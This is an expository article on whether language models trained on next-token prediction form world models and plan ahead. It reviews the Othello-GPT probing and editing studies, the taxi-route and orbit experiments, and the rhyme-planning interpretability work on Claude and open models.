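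Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued the opposite with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to write that after similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus fails because it can't connect the words with sticks or bears.

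Bender and Koller define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a model can't learn meaning from any amount of text alone, because text contains no examples of this relation. Likewise, they argue that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub couldn't learn to run a program, because the code doesn't come with its results. They concede that some code includes tests that pair inputs with expected outputs, but they count these tests as partial evidence of meaning rather than pure form.

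When Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 the question about the bear, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots answer such questions sensibly. Their answers don't by themselves refute the argument, because many of these chatbots are also trained on images and on people's ratings of their answers, and Bender and Koller exempt systems trained on more than the form of language.

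Both sides describe text as a projection of something else, but they disagree about whether a learner can recover that source from the text. This is easier to test with a board game than with ordinary text, because nobody can write down the whole state of the world behind a novel.

### Othello without a board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello games. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

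The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If Black opens with C5, the white disc on D5 lies between C5 and E5, so it turns black. White can then reply on C4, C6 or E6.

Othello-GPT received only the names of the squares played, in order. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The researchers gave it no board or rules, and its weights started out random, so it began with no information that C5 is next to D5 or that a move on one square can change another.

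One version of the network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 140,000 championship games. In the random games every legal move is equally likely, so the network minimises its loss by dividing the probability evenly among the legal moves, however good or bad the moves are. After C5, that means one third each for C4, C6 and E6.

On new games, the first version's most likely move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The championship version's error rate was 5.17%. To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02%. Memorised move lists cannot explain this result, although different orders of play can lead to the same position.

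### Reading the board with a probe

A network could predict legal moves by tracking the board or by some other method. A world representation is an internal state that tracks the situation the text describes and that the model uses to make its predictions. These two conditions need separate tests.

Li and colleagues used probes for the first part. After each move, every layer of Othello-GPT produces 512 numbers, called its activations. The researchers collected activations from many points in many games and used a simple program to work out the true position at each point. For each square, they then trained a small classifier, the probe, to predict from the activations whether the square was empty, black or white. They kept Othello-GPT's own weights fixed and tested the probes on activations that had not been used to train them.

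The simplest kind of probe is linear. For each of the three answers, it multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results, then it picks the answer with the highest total. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, while always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Probes with one additional layer of calculation were wrong only 1.7% of the time in the best case.

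The more important comparison is with an untrained network, because a probe can learn to work out part of the board state itself. The same two-layer probe had an error rate of 26.2% on a network with random weights, in which some traces of the moves also survive. The drop from 26.2% to 1.7% is therefore due to what Othello-GPT learned in training. But it doesn't show that Othello-GPT uses the board state to predict moves. A probe finds a correlation between activations and the board, and the network might base its predictions on something else.

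### Changing the internal board

To test whether the network uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues changed the activations and observed the predictions. They chose one square and adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer as the network finished its calculation, because those layers could otherwise restore the original position.

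Suppose the game opens with C5, which leaves a black disc on D5, and a researcher then changes D5 to white inside the network without changing the list of moves. The edit should lead the network to favour B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5, which are White's legal moves on the edited board. B5, D3 and F5 are newly legal, while C6 is no longer legal because it depended on trapping a black disc on D5. A network that relied only on the list of moves would still favour C4, C6 and E6.

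Li and colleagues ran 2,000 such tests. In each one, they counted two kinds of error, judged by the edited board: illegal moves among the network's top predictions and legal moves missing from them. Without the edit, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors because they fitted the original board. With the edit, the average fell to 0.12.

Half of the tests used positions that no legal game can reach. The edited board in the example is one of these, because Black's move to C5 always flips D5. In these tests the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised the right replies to such positions from its training data.

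After the edit, the network's predictions moved to squares that were legal moves on the edited board. This is stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy. The predictions would have stayed the same if the network never used the board information, and they would have become worse in no particular direction if the edit had merely damaged the calculation.

### Mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes failed. Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, and doesn't record black and white in a simple way. The table compares the two ways of recording discs for the opening move C5.

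| Square | Before C5, Black to move | After C5, White to move |
|---|---|---|
| C5 | empty | black, "yours" |
| D4 | black, "mine" | black, "yours" |
| D5 | white, "yours" | black, "yours" |
| E4 | white, "yours" | white, "mine" |
| E5 | black, "mine" | black, "yours" |

The disc on D5 changes colour but keeps its label, because it belongs to the waiting player both before and after the move. The discs that are not flipped change labels. This code suits the task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of one's own discs and the opponent's.

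To get from "mine" to "black", a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, because "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. No weighted sum can make this switch, but an additional layer can, which is why the two-layer probe succeeded. Linear probes that Nanda and colleagues trained on "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right 99.6% of the time in the best layer.

Each linear probe also gives a direction in the network's activations. Nanda and colleagues could therefore edit the board by adding a multiple of that direction to the activations in each layer, without the step-by-step adjustment. They also removed discs from the board. The figures are the average number of errors per test, judged against the edited board.

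| Edit | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change a disc's colour, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: change a disc's colour, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

*Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) rebuilt the linear probes and also found that simple edits along their directions made the network predict almost exactly the legal moves of the edited position.

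### Does the probe do the work?

One objection is that the board came from the researchers, who knew the rules, computed the right answers and trained a classifier to produce them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) compares this with a climate model. No variable in the model stands for a jet stream. Someone with the right background knowledge can still find jet streams in its calculations, but nobody would conclude from this that the model understands them.

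The linear result weakens this objection, since a linear probe can compute very little itself, and the edits weaken it further. An apparent map of the board is less convincing evidence. Li and colleagues plotted the probes' directions for all 64 squares and found that neighbouring squares tended to lie close together. But a jumbled version of the same grid appeared for the untrained network, so the probing method may produce part of the pattern. Beckmann and Queloz got a clearer grid from the linear probes, but did not test whether the network uses it.

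Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, looked for evidence that doesn't require a probe. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. Every model trained on the full set of random games predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time, but with only 2,000 games the error rates were between 34% and 77%. Earlier training on ordinary language didn't clearly help and sometimes made the results worse.

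Yuan and Søgaard then compared the networks with each other, using a method that linguists developed to match the vocabularies of two languages without a dictionary. The method looks for a linear transformation that maps one network's activations onto another's. They report accuracies of up to 99% without giving the method any matching pairs, and they also found the spatial structure of the board in the way the networks represent moves. The comparison used no probe, so the agreement can't come from one. But part of the agreement could come from the input, since all the networks read the same kind of move list. This makes it weaker evidence about the board than the edits are.

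Sparse autoencoders are another way to study a network's internal representations without specifying in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers must then interpret each direction by examining which inputs activate it. *How GPT learns layer by layer*, a study from January 2025, used this method on an Othello network and found board patterns in the early layers and features that follow the changing position in the deeper ones.

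### One board or many local rules

Someone who accepts that the network represents the board might still question how the network computes it. A programmer would start with the opening position and update it after each move, which takes up to 60 steps. Othello-GPT can't do this because it has only eight layers, as Nanda and colleagues point out.

Beckmann and Queloz describe research from 2024 that found many local rules instead. One rule updates a few particular squares when a player moves to A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts of the network detect specific patterns that make a move legal. Some "clock neurons" respond to how far the game has gone and raise the probability of moves that are more common late in the game, such as those on the edge. Individual rules can be wrong, but later layers often correct the errors.

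The network also takes shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the whole board could be read correctly with the first layer at which the predicted moves were correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. By then few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler test may be enough. Yet the internal board still affected the predictions late in the game. When the researchers edited it, the predictions averaged only 0.11 errors against the edited board.

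These findings are consistent with the edits, because a collection of local rules can produce an internal board that other rules then use. But they affect how far one can trust the board. A collection of rules may have gaps where training provided few examples, whereas a single procedure for flipping discs would work in every position. Later tests found that the board is fragile, especially when different positions have the same legal moves. In other tasks too, such as predicting taxi routes, a network can predict accurately even though its internal model is incoherent.

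Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, offer an explanation of the fragility. At any moment, many squares make no difference to which moves are legal, so the loss on the next move gives the network no reason to record them. It does record them, though less well. Rofin and colleagues separated three ways in which training can shape what the network computes at a given move:

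- The prediction of the next move can reward it directly.
- The predictions of later moves can reward it, because the network can draw on earlier activations when it makes them.
- The network uses the same weights at every move, so a calculation that it learns because it helps at move 30 also takes place at move 10.

Researchers retrained the network and measured how much each influence contributed to the final board representation. For squares that didn't matter to the next move, shared weights had the largest effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 9.9 on the researchers' scale. The interval for later moves was 0.6 to 3.1. The direct influence had no clear effect on these squares, with an interval of −4.7 to 2.7, but it was clearly positive for squares that did matter. Training on the next token can therefore produce a fuller representation than predicting that token requires,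 though the loss supports some parts of the representation much more strongly than others.

Such a picture is more useful if it supports new plans. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, tested whether it does in five standard planning domains. STRIPS is an old notation that lists what must be true before an action and what the action changes. For example, unlocking a door requires a key and makes the door unlocked. The researchers trained transformers on sequences of actions, with no description of the states in between, and extracted explicit rules from the trained models. An ordinary planning program could use these rules to solve problems with new starting points and goals.

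A standard transformer didn't generalise to long sequences, but one whose attention favours the most recent relevant action did. The training data included sequences marked as invalid, which gives more information than text alone usually does. The experiments show that a network can learn a usable model of a small world from sequences of actions, but ordinary language models aren't trained under these conditions.

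### Models trained on ordinary text

In Othello, the list of moves determines the whole position. Text omits most of the world, and some of what it includes is false. Evidence from Othello therefore can't settle what a model learns from text, although the same methods can be used to study it.

Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama 2 and found directions for longitude and latitude and for particular historical periods. Nobody gave the model a map or a timeline, so it must have learned these spatial and temporal relationships from what texts mention together and what they say about places and dates. Like the accurate probes on Othello-GPT before anyone had edited its internal representation of the board, these probes show that the model contains the information, but a separate test is needed to show that it uses the information to make predictions.

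Such tests exist for other kinds of content. Beckmann and Queloz describe work by Templeton and colleagues, who used a sparse autoencoder on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They found a direction in the model's activations that became active when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in images. It reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the answer began, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

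The experiment shows that the direction influences what the model writes, but it is a cruder test than the Othello edit, because the rules of Othello determine exactly which predictions should change. A comparable test of a map would change a city's location in the model's internal map and check whether the model's answers about distances, time zones and neighbouring countries changed to match. Claude 3 Sonnet also processes images and has been through post-training, so one can't attribute everything inside it to next-token prediction on text.

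Newer work traces longer calculations. Beckmann and Queloz report that in 2025 Gurnee and other researchers found how Claude 3.5 Haiku detects that a line of text is nearly full. The model represents the number of characters so far and the length of a full line, and compares the two by rotating one representation relative to the other. These representations concern position on a page rather than in the world. Beckmann and Queloz also suggest that a representation of the year 1900 could suppress the usual link between the Golden Gate Bridge and San Francisco, since the bridge opened in 1937. They knew of no experiment that had tested this.

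### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz think the question of whether language models understand is too coarse. They take understanding to mean grasping how things are connected, and distinguish three kinds by what is connected.

Conceptual understanding is the ability to connect different representations of the same thing. A model has it if "the orange bridge in San Francisco", the bridge's name in another language and a photograph of it all activate the same internal feature, and the model uses that feature. The experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet provide evidence of this kind of understanding in a large commercial model.

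State-of-the-world understanding connects things through facts that could have been otherwise, such as the fact that Marie Curie was a physicist. It can be static, when the weights hold a fact that doesn't change, or dynamic, when the model updates its picture as events unfold. They use Othello-GPT as their main example of the dynamic kind, and the edits make it a strong one. But they warn against extending the result to the real world, which has no fixed set of squares and no complete record of moves.

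Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that produces them. A clear example is the small network that learned to add on a circle instead of storing a table of sums. The evidence for large language models is more mixed. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the sum at around 92 and another computes its last digit, 5. Together they give 95. These pathways also work for sums that are new to the model, but they look more like a set of useful tricks than a single principle.

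None of the three kinds requires the link to things outside language that Bender and Koller insist on. Yuan and Søgaard present their Othello results as a counterexample to the octopus argument. The results count against the idea that a system that learns only from form can learn only superficial patterns, because Othello-GPT recovered a structure that its data never displayed. But Othello-GPT could not identify a real disc on a table, and the researchers supplied the connection between its activations and an actual board. Whether this missing link matters depends on whether one accepts Bender and Koller's definition of meaning.

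Even when a model has a general mechanism, that mechanism may not determine the answer. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a mix of stored text, shortcuts and general rules that work in parallel with little central control. They cite work by Merullo and colleagues, who removed the parts of a model's weights that matter only for a few inputs. The model then largely lost the ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but it kept most of its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given.

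In tests of logic, other researchers found a mechanism that correctly follows the form of an argument, but associations with the argument's content often override it. Models readily accept that if all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits, then all apples are fruits. They are less likely to accept the equally valid argument that if all apples are "vegetations" and all vegetations are institutions, then all apples are institutions.

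## Taxi routes and planetary orbits: good prediction from a wrong model

Training on lists of moves gave Othello-GPT an internal representation of the board that its predictions depend on. But a network can predict accurately without forming such a representation. In two studies led by Keyon Vafa of Harvard University, networks predicted taxi routes and planetary orbits almost perfectly, yet failed tests that a network with a coherent model of the streets or of gravity would have passed.

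### Manhattan without a map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on driving directions. They represented Manhattan as a network of 4,580 junctions joined by 9,846 streets. Each training sequence named a starting junction and a destination, then listed compass directions such as "N, NW, E" and finished with an end token. Taxi records contain only the pickup and drop-off points, so they generated the routes themselves. One dataset contained shortest paths, another contained shortest paths with randomly altered street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third contained random walks.

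On new trips, the direction each network rated most likely was legal (a street led that way) nearly 100% of the time. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new start-destination pairs.

The researchers then used the random-walk network to generate routes between 6,400 pairs of junctions and wrote a program to fit a map to them. The program used real streets wherever possible and added a new one only when a route contained an impossible turn. The resulting map included flyovers and streets with impossible orientations, such as one labelled northwest that ran east. For comparison, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map fitted to these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random.

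Finally, they forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal direction from which the destination could still be reached. The table gives the share of valid rides.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
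| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A program with a correct map would score 100% throughout.

### Same junction, different junctions

Counting legal next turns is a weak test of whether a model has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A predictor that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, but its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. If the players choose columns at random, this predictor has the lowest possible loss, ln 7 or 1.95 nats per move, until the first column fills.

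Longer continuations can expose the problem. Suppose "north, east" and "east, north" lead from the same start to the same junction. Any continuation that is legal after one route is then legal after the other. If a network accepts "north, north, west" after only one of them, it fails the researchers' compression test.

The distinction test uses routes that end at different junctions. Suppose a street runs north from each junction, but the second junction's street stops after one block. "North" is then legal at both junctions, while "north, north" is legal only at the first. A network with a correct map should accept "north, north" after a route ending at the first junction and reject it after a route ending at the second.

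The researchers counted a continuation as accepted if the network gave every direction in it a probability above 1%. The network trained on shortest paths scored 10% on the compression test and identified 20% of the continuations that distinguish one junction from another. The random-walk network identified nearly all of these continuations but scored 50% on compression. When the researchers limited the continuations to a single direction, its compression score rose to 100%.

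The same tests gave very different results for the two Othello networks from Li and colleagues' study. The network trained on random games scored 98% on compression, and the one trained on championship games scored 0%. With random detours on 10% of moves, 97% of the first network's games stayed legal, compared with 5% of the second's.

### Orbits without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived these orbits from general laws, which also give other quantities, such as the force on a planet. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's laws.

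Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next coordinates. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the coordinates (R² above 0.9999). Its squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 1/6,000 of the error from repeating the last position.

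The researchers then fine-tuned the network, which means that they trained it further on a small dataset for a new task. The task was to predict the gravitational force on a planet. According to Newton, its size is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network's predictions were poor. To see what law they followed, the researchers used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. On five samples of solar systems it produced five different formulas. In one of them, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), so it didn't depend on distance at all.

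A simple learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the data were sufficient. But the strange formulas may not be laws stored in the network, because a formula search applied to poor predictions also fits their errors. The result is better evidence that the network didn't apply a single law than that it contained five different ones.

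### The inductive-bias probe

A few examples are usually compatible with many rules. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of these rules rather than others. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network with a model of a world should prefer rules that depend on the state of that world, and they built a test for this preference. For Othello, it works as follows:

1. Label each board 0 or 1 at random, giving the same label to all move sequences that lead to the same board.
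2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled move sequences.
3. Record its predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new labels, 100 times in all.

The labels are random, so no single prediction is right or wrong. But a network that relies on the board should give two sequences the same label whenever they lead to the same board, and should often give them different labels when the boards differ. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (perfect), the Othello transformer scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer without pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84. For the orbits, the labels were numerical functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, and the network again did poorly.

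The Othello networks were especially likely to confuse boards that had the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the board, the predicted boards often contained errors but still had exactly the same legal moves as the real ones.

A low score doesn't prove that a network has no internal board. Li and colleagues edited the board inside a similar network, and its predictions changed to match the edited board. The two results are compatible if a network uses its board to predict moves but doesn't rely on it when it learns something new from 100 examples. Pretraining helped on less artificial tasks with more data. The pretrained transformer identified which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a transformer without pretraining.

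### Why the loss allows a wrong model

Different mechanisms can give the same probabilities on the training data and therefore have the same loss, as with stored and calculated sums. When many different models perform similarly, statisticians call this the Rashomon effect.

Errors in rare contexts barely affect the average loss, but those contexts may be more common later. If a flawed network's loss is 2 nats higher than a sound one's in 0.1% of the training data, its average loss is only 0.002 nats higher. If the same contexts make up 5% of a later test, the difference is 0.1 nats. Contexts that never occur in training add nothing to the loss. The training data for the network trained on shortest paths contained no detours, so the network's behaviour after a detour had no effect on its training loss.

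For orbits, even unlimited data of the same kind might not help. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces predict the same positions for a planet circling a sun. They differ in what else they can explain, which the loss doesn't measure.

The 2024 study proves that a network recovers the correct street map if, after every possible legal route, it accepts all the legal next turns and no others. But real training covers only a fraction of the routes, and a network whose score rounds to 100% can still make errors.

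### A faithful map that the network uses unreliably

The reconstructed map shows the network's behaviour, which could go wrong even if the network had a good map inside it. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found such a map in the activations of the random-walk network. For 99.6% of junctions, they could tell from the activations, with at least 90% accuracy, that the taxi was there. For 89% of legal moves, they could also use a probe to identify the next junction.

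The researchers then tested whether the network used this information. In each trial, the taxi was one move from its destination, and they changed the network's internal representation of the taxi's location to another junction, from which a different move led to the destination. The network chose the correct move for the new location in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when the edits were towards random junctions and 0% without an edit.

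The network failed mainly because it lost track of the taxi's location. It represents more than 4,500 junctions in a space of a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap and can interfere. This is often harmless, because junctions with the same legal moves have similar representations, so when the network confuses two junctions, a move that is legal at one is usually legal at the other. But on unusual routes the signal for the true location weakens, and the signal for a quite different junction can become stronger.

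The signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was at least 20 moves from its destination. These situations made up 0.1% of ordinary rides but 5.4% of the rides used to draw the map. Forced detours had a similar effect because they kept moving the taxi away from its destination.

Beckmann and colleagues also checked 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The network correctly represented both routes in every pair as ending at the same junction, even though 94 pairs failed the test. The errors arose later, during the continuations. Strengthening the correct location inside the network after each move raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Weak location signals therefore explain part of the failure, though strengthening them didn't eliminate it.

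The defence doesn't extend to the networks trained on shortest paths and altered shortest paths, in which the researchers could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of junctions. For these networks, the evidence from activations supports the original verdict. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites the taxi study to show that accurate next-token prediction can overstate how coherent a model's picture of the world is. That conclusion still holds given the new evidence, but a strange map drawn from a network's routes doesn't prove that its internal map is equally strange.

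### Ellipses or forces

The orbit result also depended on how the researchers presented the data. They divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token, so the network started with no information about which intervals were close together. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the network had learned only a rough map of space. The best linear readout of its coordinate tokens had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. Because gravity depends on distance, a network with such an inaccurate map had little chance of computing the force.

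Liu and colleagues therefore trained networks on the coordinates as continuous numbers. They added noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the networks learned to cope with their own errors, and varied how many positions a network could see. Newton's laws need only two:

x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a(t) × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and a is the acceleration due to gravity. A network given only two positions has to compute this acceleration, but one given 100 can fit an ellipse to the path instead.

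The networks' activations matched this expectation. With two positions, linear probes recovered the force almost perfectly (R² about 0.999) and the ellipse's parameters less well (about 0.9). With 100 positions, the pattern reversed. The researchers didn't edit these representations, so the probes don't prove that the networks used them.

The networks given more positions also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. In this experiment, the objective therefore favoured Kepler's description over Newton's. The ellipse describes the orbit correctly, but it isn't enough to calculate a force in a new situation.

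### What makes one coherent model the cheaper solution

Training should favour a coherent model when shortcuts raise the loss or when a network has no room for them. The best evidence comes from varied data such as random walks, which visit places from many directions and include wrong turns, so a list of common routes doesn't help much. The random-walk dataset was also much larger than the dataset of shortest paths (4.7 billion tokens against 120 million), but size can't be the whole explanation. The dataset of altered shortest paths contained 1.7 billion tokens, yet the network trained on it scored only 5% on compression, compared with 10% for ordinary shortest paths.

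Evidence that limited capacity pushes a network to learn a single map is mixed. One map should take less space than many separate tricks, just as a rule for division takes less space than a table of answers. Beckmann and colleagues found that a narrower random-walk network, with 384 numbers in each internal state instead of 1,600, completed 77.5% of detour rides, compared with 63.1% for the larger one. But the two networks' internal maps were about equally good, so the smaller network seems to have done better by using its map more reliably. The two networks also trained for different lengths of time.

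Limiting a network's access to the past may matter more than limiting its number of weights. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that a transformer has little need to keep a complete summary of the situation because it can look up earlier tokens. Recurrent networks have to carry the past forward in a fixed-size summary. In the 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues, recurrent networks tended to use the true state more than the transformer did when that state was a position on a short line, but they had no consistent advantage on Othello.

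Another approach is to change the task so that it penalises incoherence. Teoh and colleagues train a transformer to predict the next token and also its own next internal state, using only its current state and that token. They prove that a network that does both perfectly must keep all past information that helps predict the future. When Beckmann and colleagues tested this method on the narrower taxi network, the share of streets they could read correctly rose from 82% to 95%, but success on detours rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

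Predicting several tokens ahead solves only part of the problem. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* that it makes the network represent routes with the same future more similarly, but can also strengthen shortcuts that don't exist. They reduced this problem by also requiring the predicted internal states to match the real ones. Examples of illegal sequences can also be used to penalise incoherence directly, and Núñez-Molina and colleagues used them when they extracted working planning rules from transformers.

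### Tests on large general models

The taxi and orbit networks had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were each trained on only one kind of sequence. A large language model has also been trained on maps, physics textbooks and explanations of Newton's laws, so results from the small networks may not apply to it.

Early tests on large models found similar gaps. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every puzzle about how three people were seated when the clues determined the answer. But it scored only 21% on compression, because it often judged a new clue differently after two sets of clues that allowed the same seating arrangements. In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, then asked for the remaining force values. The predictions were mostly poor. But the test covered only five solar systems,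 and the prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces, so the models also had to guess what the task was.

Models trained to reason at length have since become better at navigation. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) tested whether models could find their way through partly unknown grids described in text. Only reasoning models did this well. GPT-5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B had few or no collisions on the way to a goal.

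*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, in which a model must discover laws that differ from those in textbooks. Its 22 simulated worlds have features such as invisible particles or forces that change over time. A model could place test particles, observe their noisy paths and fit the parameters of a proposed law. It then submitted an explanation and a program that predicted new paths. To pass, it needed both a small prediction error and a nearly perfect score for the explanation.

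The strongest of eleven models passed about half of the worlds. The models can't have passed by recalling the laws from their training data, since the researchers had changed those laws. They usually failed when a world contained something hidden, such as an unseen type of particle. These results don't measure the effect of next-token prediction alone, because post-training and the experiments also contributed to them.

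Among these much larger models, too, the one with the smallest prediction error didn't give the best explanations, and it gained less from additional experiments. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to fit the data without revising the underlying idea. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) describes a similar weakness in reasoning models that explored unfamiliar environments. The models often kept their first account of how an environment worked even after seeing evidence against it.

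## Rhymes and path-finding puzzles: whether next-token training teaches planning ahead

Language models learn to predict one token at a time, and many people infer that they can look only one token ahead. On this view, a model has no information about how a sentence will end when it begins writing it.

Next-token training can reward planning ahead, because the best prediction for the next token can depend on the tokens after it. Suppose a riddle describes an animal, and the answer so far reads "It is". If the answer continues with "an elephant" in 80% of such texts and "a whale" in 20%, a model gets the lowest loss by giving "an" four times the probability of "a". It can't do this reliably unless it works out something about the noun before it writes the article.

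The loss at later tokens also trains the calculations at earlier ones, because a transformer uses its internal states from earlier tokens to predict later ones. This is one way Othello-GPT came to record squares that did not affect the next move. Next-token training can therefore teach a model to prepare for later tokens, but experiments are needed to find out when it does.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

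In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise such a line, starting with any sensible words and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

They traced the calculation with a second network, which imitates the model's layers using features people can interpret. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, they found active features for words that rhyme with "grab it". These features activated others for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

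When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with other rhymes much more often, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they activated a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the model ended the line with "green" even though it didn't rhyme. These changes affected the ending only when the researchers made them at the line break.

The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features raised the probability of "like", which introduces a comparison. After another first line, "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With the "green" feature active, it built a different line to reach that word: "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

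In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have chosen the rhyme without planning ahead, or the method may have missed the features.

Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training, so its couplets can't show what next-token prediction teaches alone. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, including base models, using a simpler method called steering. For example, they averaged a model's activations at the end of first lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". They then added 1.5 times this difference to the activations at a single token of a new poem that rhymed with "sick".

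Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the original one. The words leading up to the rhyme changed too. One model had followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with a line ending in "where true joy will sing". When it was steered towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To check that the earlier words led up to the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete what was left. Every model still supplied a word with the right sound more often than chance. When the researchers steered answers to questions towards a noun that begins with a consonant, all the models wrote "a" more often and "an" less often. Post-trained models generally showed stronger effects, but base models showed them too, so next-token prediction alone can produce this behaviour.

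Maar and colleagues conclude that planning of this kind is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters. But in most of the models, steering worked well only at the last word of the first line. That word sets the rhyme, so steering there may have changed only the sound the model went on to match, not an ending it had already chosen. Steering at the line break, as in the experiment on Claude, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

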